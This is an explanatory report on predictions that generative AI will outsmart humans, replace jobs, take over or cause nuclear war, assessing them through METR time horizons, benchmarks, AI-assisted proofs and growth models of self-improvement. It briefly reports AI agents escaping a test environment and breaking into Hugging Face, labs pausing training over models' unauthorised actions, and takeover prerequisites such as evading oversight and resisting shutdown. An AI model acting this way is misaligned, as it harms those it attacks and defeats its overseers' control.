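# Predictions that generative AI will outsmart humans, replace millions of jobs, take over the world or cause nuclear war, and how they have been assessed

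## What was predicted, by whom, and in what words

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions after training on large amounts of data. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought it to the general public at the end of 2022. Since the spring of 2023, researchers and company heads have variously predicted that it will become smarter than any human, replace millions of jobs, take control of the world away from people, or lead to nuclear war. Many people have predicted when AI will become smarter than any human, but plain statements that it will start a nuclear war are much rarer.

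### Models, agents and three contested terms

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are neural networks: mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and code, and it repeatedly predicts what comes next. After "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the training software then adjusts all the numbers slightly so that "Paris" would have scored a little higher. The model acquires facts and skills as a by-product of better prediction, without anyone entering them by hand. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 that these grow as developers add data.

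A pretrained network only continues text, so developers train it further. In one method, people compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In another, the model attempts mathematics and programming problems, and software rewards solutions that pass its checks. Will DePue, who once worked with the pretraining researcher Jacob Coxon, says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that "Jacob is building the brain" and someone else then trains it how to behave.

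An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, an ordinary program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Recent warnings are mostly about agents because they can move files, send messages or break into a server, while a chatbot only answers and waits for the next message.

Three terms recur in the predictions, but speakers use them differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual fields. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, blurs the two by defining AGI as "human-or-better intelligence". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence. Many expect superintelligence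 to arrive through self-improvement, but a machine could be superintelligent without it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The word "doom" covers both. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The ambiguity confuses insiders too. When the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in November 2026 that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others use them for something much milder. The blogger thezvi reproduces the exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

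### From the pause letter to Coxon's resignation

The predictions reached the general public within about ten weeks in 2023. In March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. The letter contains three of the four predictions, phrased as questions about whether people should "automate away all the jobs", build minds that might outsmart and replace them, and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

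At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research underlies current AI systems, announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories called for treating the reduction of extinction risk from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of the three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). David Krueger, the researcher who proposed the format, chose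 one sentence over a longer letter to win broader agreement, so the statement gives no mechanism, probability or date for extinction. Critics, including Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should attend to the harms AI was already causing.

The company heads gave dates. Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Altman wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later, according to a Fortune headline, Microsoft's AI chief predicted that all white-collar work would be automated within 18 months.

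A second wave of public alarm began on 8 September 2026, when Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years in pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He left two months before his equity would have vested, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The line that spread furthest, quoted in full in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, made its prediction indirectly, by saying that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

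Some of those people promptly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", a longer period than Coxon's four years. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports both posts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, and adds that more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Coxon's charge against the companies was narrower than many retellings suggest. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points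 out that he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure around it, not fake.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, admired his courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do, though Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving model capabilities in interviews. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, denied that anything of the kind would happen within six months. In her view, one could say that superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years people have had writing, and the urgent dangers are elections, wars, inequality and climate.

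The warnings grew sharper in November, after METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts forward to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, had already warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" the day after Coxon's post, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Two months later, he gave numerical estimates for a one-year horizon in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

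On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams still called the proof unverified, while thezvi's *AI #196* treats it as established. Anthropic has since cut the version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even so, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most extreme November timelines as outliers within a small community, most of whose members expect such risks in a few years, not a few months.

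Few of these predictions concern nuclear war, and none made since ChatGPT's release gives a date. Before that, in a 2018 study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040.

### Ten statements

| Speaker | Date | Subject | Claim | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, RAND | April 2018 | Nuclear war | AI could undermine nuclear deterrence | 2040 | More likely with several rival nuclear powers |
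| Signatories of the Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Extinction | Reducing extinction risk from AI deserves global priority | None | None |
| Dario Amodei, in an essay | October 2024 | Smarter than humans | "Powerful AI" could arrive | 2026 at the earliest | None, but it could take much longer |
| Dario Amodei, to Axios | May 2025 | Jobs | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years | None in the claim itself |
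| Microsoft's AI chief, in a Fortune headline | May 2026 | Jobs | AI will automate all white-collar work | 18 months | None |
| Jacob Coxon, via LBC | 8 September 2026 | Extinction | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | End of the decade | Added later: "if we don't change what we're doing" |
| Evan Hubinger, via Nolan | September 2026 | Extinction | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
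| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Smarter than humans | A "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, via Patel | 16 November 2026 | Smarter than humans | About one chance in three of superintelligence | One year | Developers do not slow down |
| Alexandr Wang, via Common Dreams | 22 November 2026 | Smarter than humans; takeover | Superintelligence "is arriving" and people may lose control of it | None; the next year is decisive | The industry stays on its "default path" |

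### Warnings, future systems and consequences

Several of the 2026 statements are conditional, which is easily missed when they are retold. Coxon accepts the label "doomer" only for someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". A person can give such a warning in the hope of preventing the outcome. Wang was just as explicit the day after his post, writing that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

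Christiano has given both a forecast and estimates that depend on how AI is developed. When Patel asked him for the risk of an AI takeover over the next year, he answered that it looked more like 10% than 1%. He put it significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that took real time. In a lecture series the same month, he put the risk at roughly 50%, but that figure had no one-year limit and assumed a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Quoting the 50% without these conditions presents a warning as a forecast.

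The condition also affects when the forecast would count as wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, and the heads of rival laboratories agreed that the pace should come down. If they do slow down and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues would not have been wrong, and the argument would be about whether the slowdown was "substantial". thezvi thinks some readers of the November forecasts have gone too far in now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He takes that possibility seriously but puts even the automated researcher at somewhat under 50% for that year.

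The extinction claims are about future systems, not the chatbots people use now. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, in an interview that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes; the worst he expected of current models was hacking and damage to infrastructure. Hubinger said the same about extinction in his reply. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, likewise found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But in July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Christiano thinks the remaining improvement could take as little as a year.

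Some sceptical statements are only about current methods. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it unlikely that "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI. Barfield contrasts both with the company heads' optimism, which is fair because the companies were relying on those approaches. But someone could agree with LeCun and the survey majority and still expect superintelligence from a different design.

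A claim about what a system can do is also weaker than a claim about what will happen because of it. Lifland and colleagues define their Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than keep the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that a stronger system, able to automate all white-collar work, will exist before 2028. Such a system could exist while most office workers still had their jobs, because employers would have to buy it, trust it and reorganise around it. Amodei's claim of May 2025 is about jobs disappearing, so employment figures can confirm or refute it, whereas the 18-month headline predicts only that AI will automate work, not what will happen to the people who did it.

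People discussing AI takeover also use the word "timelines" for several different periods, which thezvi lists separately: the time until a system with a given ability exists, until it has some effect on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A forecaster who expects the system in 2027 has not dated any of the other events. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence at one in three and the chance of takeover at about 10%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because only the first assumes that nobody slows down.

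Of the ten, the Statement on AI Risk is the most likely to be mistaken for a nuclear prediction, because it mentions "nuclear war". The signatories cited nuclear war and pandemics as examples of dangers that governments already take seriously, and asked for AI to be given similar priority. They described no path from AI to a missile launch, and they did not claim that the dangers are equally probable. LeCun has also compared AI with nuclear war, but to play the danger down, saying that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geist and Lohn do connect AI with nuclear war, through its effect on deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped an attacker find the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee retaliation, striking early would look less suicidal. That would make a war more likely, but Geist and Lohn do not predict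 one.

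## Smarter than any human: extrapolating from test results

The case for expecting AI to overtake every human soon rests mostly on test scores. These have climbed steadily for years as developers have put more computing power into each new model and improved its training. Forecasters extend the trend and predict that AI will soon outscore the best people. Alexandr Wang's November post adds the Riemann proof to this argument. According to ETV Bharat, he thinks AI no longer needs more raw intelligence to outperform humans in every field, only context, know-how and technical setup. He calls AI research "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis".

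Better training has clearly raised scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents faster progress on several measures, starting around when developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models write out long intermediate working before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on problems that software can check. But *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. While that share is small, a company can quickly multiply the computing it uses for reinforcement learning, but after that the amount can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

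### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extrapolate from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, the shortest of which took a second and the longest 16 hours. Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which the probability of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. One can write the curve as

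$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls off, and *H* is the horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is exactly one half. For o3, a leading OpenAI model of spring 2025, *H* came out at about 110 minutes.

A horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much sooner. It doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in 110 minutes. Nearly all the tasks involve programming or AI research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation because AI ability varies so much between kinds of work.

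### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

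The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. This sets the trend back by only a third of a doubling.

The figures at the bottom are much less certain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) gives three reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*: METR has few very long tasks, it often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models now solve nearly all of the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the Mythos figure is only a lower bound.

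Newer tests have not removed the difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In the January table, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, doubling every four months by 8, and doubling every 89 days by about 17.

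### Extending the line to a month of work

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would have to grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings, to reach a working month of 167 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, that would take about 10 months, until January 2027. With a doubling time of four months, it would take 13.5 months, until about May 2027, and with one of seven months, about 24 months, until March 2028.

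The wait also depends on the starting point. From the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, only 1.3 doublings remain, while from the lower end there are five. Combined with the different doubling times, this means the wait could be from four months to almost three years.

The trend has held up fairly well under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates above by 3.5 to 8.5 months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people,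 a possibility that remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem when he refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon is near the start of the range where difficulty barely rises, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is beyond it, so some of the apparent progress between them reflects longer tasks that were not much harder. Progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not inflated in this way.

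Lewis (2026) takes the complaint further in *General capability*. He argues that nobody can establish that capability itself is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", because no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. This seems right about capability in general, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast about task length, because hours are real units and an employer cares whether a system can finish a month's work.

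Even a horizon of 167 hours would fall short of the prediction, because it would mean that the system completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled professional a month. The best human may be able to do things that an ordinary professional could not do in any number of months, and METR's chart does not show what that person can do. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely a takeover is.

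### Tests that lasted months

Other tests were meant to be hard for AI in particular. François Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* reports that an OpenAI model scored 75.7% on them, against 64.2% for people. Chollet said he needed to switch his worldview about what AI can do.

A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts systems into abstract environments where they have to learn new skills efficiently. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and on 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9%.

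Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra reached that last number with a special harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that rival developers could not use. The number is therefore not directly comparable with the others. With the neutral harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months is still very fast. The foundation added that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle environments with fixed rules lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

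AI models took a little longer to reach high scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% fourteen months later. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the set, because Epoch AI revised the problems between them after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. That many errors is a serious flaw in a benchmark, but it can't account for a rise from 5% to 98%.

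### Mathematics from September to November 2026

Solving an open problem is better evidence that AI can exceed people than answering a test question, because nobody already knows the answer. As recently as December 2025, a single case was news. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covers the mathematician Johannes Schmitt's report that GPT-5 had solved one alone.

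In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to Guardian figures cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof appears correct to mathematicians, but that they have not fully vetted it.

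Credit for the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI used the same approach that he and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing with AI tools. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with those tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If people did supply the approach, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can find alone.

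In October OpenAI posted hundreds of further results. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes that confirming them could take some time.

The Riemann Hypothesis has been by far the most thoroughly checked. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½. On 20 November Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released a proof written in Lean after working with Claude for about six weeks.

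Lean's core program, its kernel, checks every step of a proof. A proof that passes may still not establish the intended result if its author encoded a subtly different statement, added an unproved assumption, or exploited a bug in the checker. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, checked for these problems in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorem uses the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the proof depends only on three standard axioms. Independently written checkers accepted it. Two checks were still running when he posted his results, but the official kernel had accepted the proof by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

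News stories from those two days that describe the result as unverified are therefore out of date. The checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not the broader extended version, which Alpöge only expects his method to apply to. The Clay prize also requires publication, general acceptance and a two-year wait.

A proof checker cannot establish how much of the work Claude did, so the evidence is mainly Alpöge's own account. He steered the research toward a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has not yet mastered much of the surrounding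 mathematics. By this account, a specialist chose the direction and Claude then went further than he could follow, so its work was superhuman in one field but not done alone. The result also surprised Anthropic, which had said as recently as August that it did not expect Claude's methods on the problem to lead to a proof.

### Success half the time

The most common objection to METR's chart is that nobody would hire a person who fails half the time. According to a comment published with Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, unsupervised commercial use requires a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%, but 50% is already transformative where a person reviews the output and discards the failures.

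METR's formula gives an idea of how much requiring a higher success rate would delay the forecast. With *b* = 1, chosen for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of just under 10 minutes. If the horizon keeps doubling and the curve keeps its shape, the model needs two more doublings to reach 16 hours at 80%, and 6.6 to reach it at 99%. Requiring 99% therefore adds about 19 months if each doubling takes 89 days, and almost four years if each takes seven months. So the objection can postpone the forecast considerably without refuting it. The 99% figures deserve only limited trust, though, because a handful of badly specified tasks would be enough to distort that end of the curve.

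The mathematics results weakened this objection for tasks where answers are easy to check. If Lean rejects 999 attempted proofs and accepts one, the failures don't make the theorem any less true. The objection still applies to work such as surgery or air traffic control, where people can't keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, which much real work lacks. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that make a task harder to define. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have based its headline result on the messier half, since no model then tested succeeded on more than 30% of it. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) likewise contrasts Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could surpass "almost all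 humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027 with findings that AI fails at over 95% of remote freelance projects.

Those results predate the autumn models, but more recent data show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed on their own 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Mythos's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was already at least 16 hours in March, so the horizon on real work is several times shorter.

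Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data at OpenAI and Google that influential forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is convincing that the forecasts are too high, but whether the gap is growing depends on which trend and success rate one picks. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart or in AI 2027, an early scenario of rapid AI progress.

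OpenAI's own figures are less reassuring at lower success rates. Agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long in October. At that level of success, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, which keeps up with METR's original trend but not with the 89-day one. Someone who accepts Naam's evidence could reasonably add a year or more to the forecasts, but would struggle to argue that progress on real work has stalled.

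### Leaked questions and uneven ability

Some high scores in earlier years were partly due to memorization. GPT-4 did well on bar exams and programming problems that were probably in its training data, according to a critique that CFG recounts. METR also had to remove flawed tasks when it updated its suite in January. These are good reasons to distrust a single impressive score. But the autumn proofs have made it very hard to explain overall progress this way, because no training data contained a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The dispute over Navier–Stokes comes closest to a case of leaked answers, but the work allegedly leaked was unfinished.

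The view that AI's abilities are uneven has held up much better in 2026. In OpenAI's research data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI in a 141-hour Minecraft test. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, an explosion then destroyed its equipment, and it did almost nothing but farm potatoes for the next several hours.

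Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An OpenAI researcher claimed only that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Ethan Mollick, a business professor, calls its rival Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

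Superintelligence has to cover virtually all intellectual fields, so AI systems' uneven abilities are direct evidence against the claim that it already exists. They are weaker evidence against predictions that it will arrive soon, because a system that excels at AI research could help fix its own weaknesses.

### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think language models lack something that no amount of scaling will provide, though they don't dispute that scores have risen.

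LeCun's main argument is that the models learn from text, which describes the world in little detail. A child learns that a pushed cup will fall by watching and touching things, long before it can read. He thinks human-level AI needs a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one word (or word fragment) at a time. If each step has a probability *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 steps would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

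The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the word "irrecoverably". An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Alpöge's proof originally ran to 17 million lines, and Lean rejects invalid steps, so every step in it is valid. Evidence from 2026 has refuted this argument against long chains of work by language models.

The argument about the physical world holds up better, though Anthropic is now testing it. The company claims that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and that it beat most purpose-built systems on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Success in a simulation is still far from the skill a plumber needs to work in an unfamiliar house.

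Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases far from them. He proposes combining them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. He was also an early critic of METR's chart, warning in *The latest AI scaling graph* that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. A new proof of a 167-year-old conjecture is hard to describe as close to the training examples. But it came from a neural network working with Lean, which is symbolic software, so Marcus could fairly claim it as a success for his approach.

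Barfield reports LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. The success of the systems of late 2026 doesn't refute him, because they combine a language model with reinforcement learning, tools and programs that check their work, rather than relying on scale alone. But it makes his claim much less reassuring, because companies found these additions without first replacing the language model.

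A narrower version of both men's doubts fits the evidence better. The most impressive gains have come in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a computer can check answers and reward the right ones millions of times. Nobody has a program that can check decisions about running a hospital or negotiating a treaty the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

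## Smarter than any human: AI that speeds up AI research

AI with uneven abilities could still lead to superintelligence if it is good at AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI helps build the next with less and less human work.

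*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) traces the idea from Good through a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who called the outcome a "singularity", to Sam Altman's claim in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

Good's loop starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. The present version can start with a language model that helps with AI research but can't negotiate a treaty or fix a sink, while people still do much of the work. The model writes the code for an experiment, launches it on the company's chips, watches for faults and suggests what to try next. It can also write and mark exercises used to train its successor. The company then gives the stronger successor the same jobs.

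### A growth model with two exponents

Economists use a simple model to work out when such a loop would feed itself. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let *R* be research effort and *c* a constant. The growth rate of *A* is then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, but if it is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the speed by only 1.4, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

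While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run, so *R* rises in step with *A*, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If the first doubling of *A* takes a year and λ exceeds β by 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so the model must break down before then. If β instead exceeds λ by 0.5, the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

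Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, a point missing from Good's argument. The gain in research speed also has to keep growing. A doubled pace of research doesn't prove that an explosion has begun, because AI might make researchers twice as fast and then help no further.

### Why ten times faster can mean 3.6 times faster

The model treats research as a single activity, but a real project has many parts, and the slow ones hold up the rest. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and can't help with the other 20%. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 8 days for the first part and still 20 for the second. At 28 days, it is about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

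$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, even infinitely fast AI could make the project only five times as fast, because it would still take 20 days.

In AI research, the part that is hard to speed up might be an experiment that uses thousands of chips for weeks, or the decision about which of fifty ideas to test on those chips. That part can shrink, though. If AI already does 80% of the work ten times as fast, and the next model also does half of the remaining 20% ten times as fast, the overall speedup rises from 3.6 to 5.3.

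Bottlenecks also help explain why productivity figures are so much higher for individuals than for a whole company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff were estimating in informal Slack polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. A twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work would only double the overall pace. METR gives the polls little weight because staff answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

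### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

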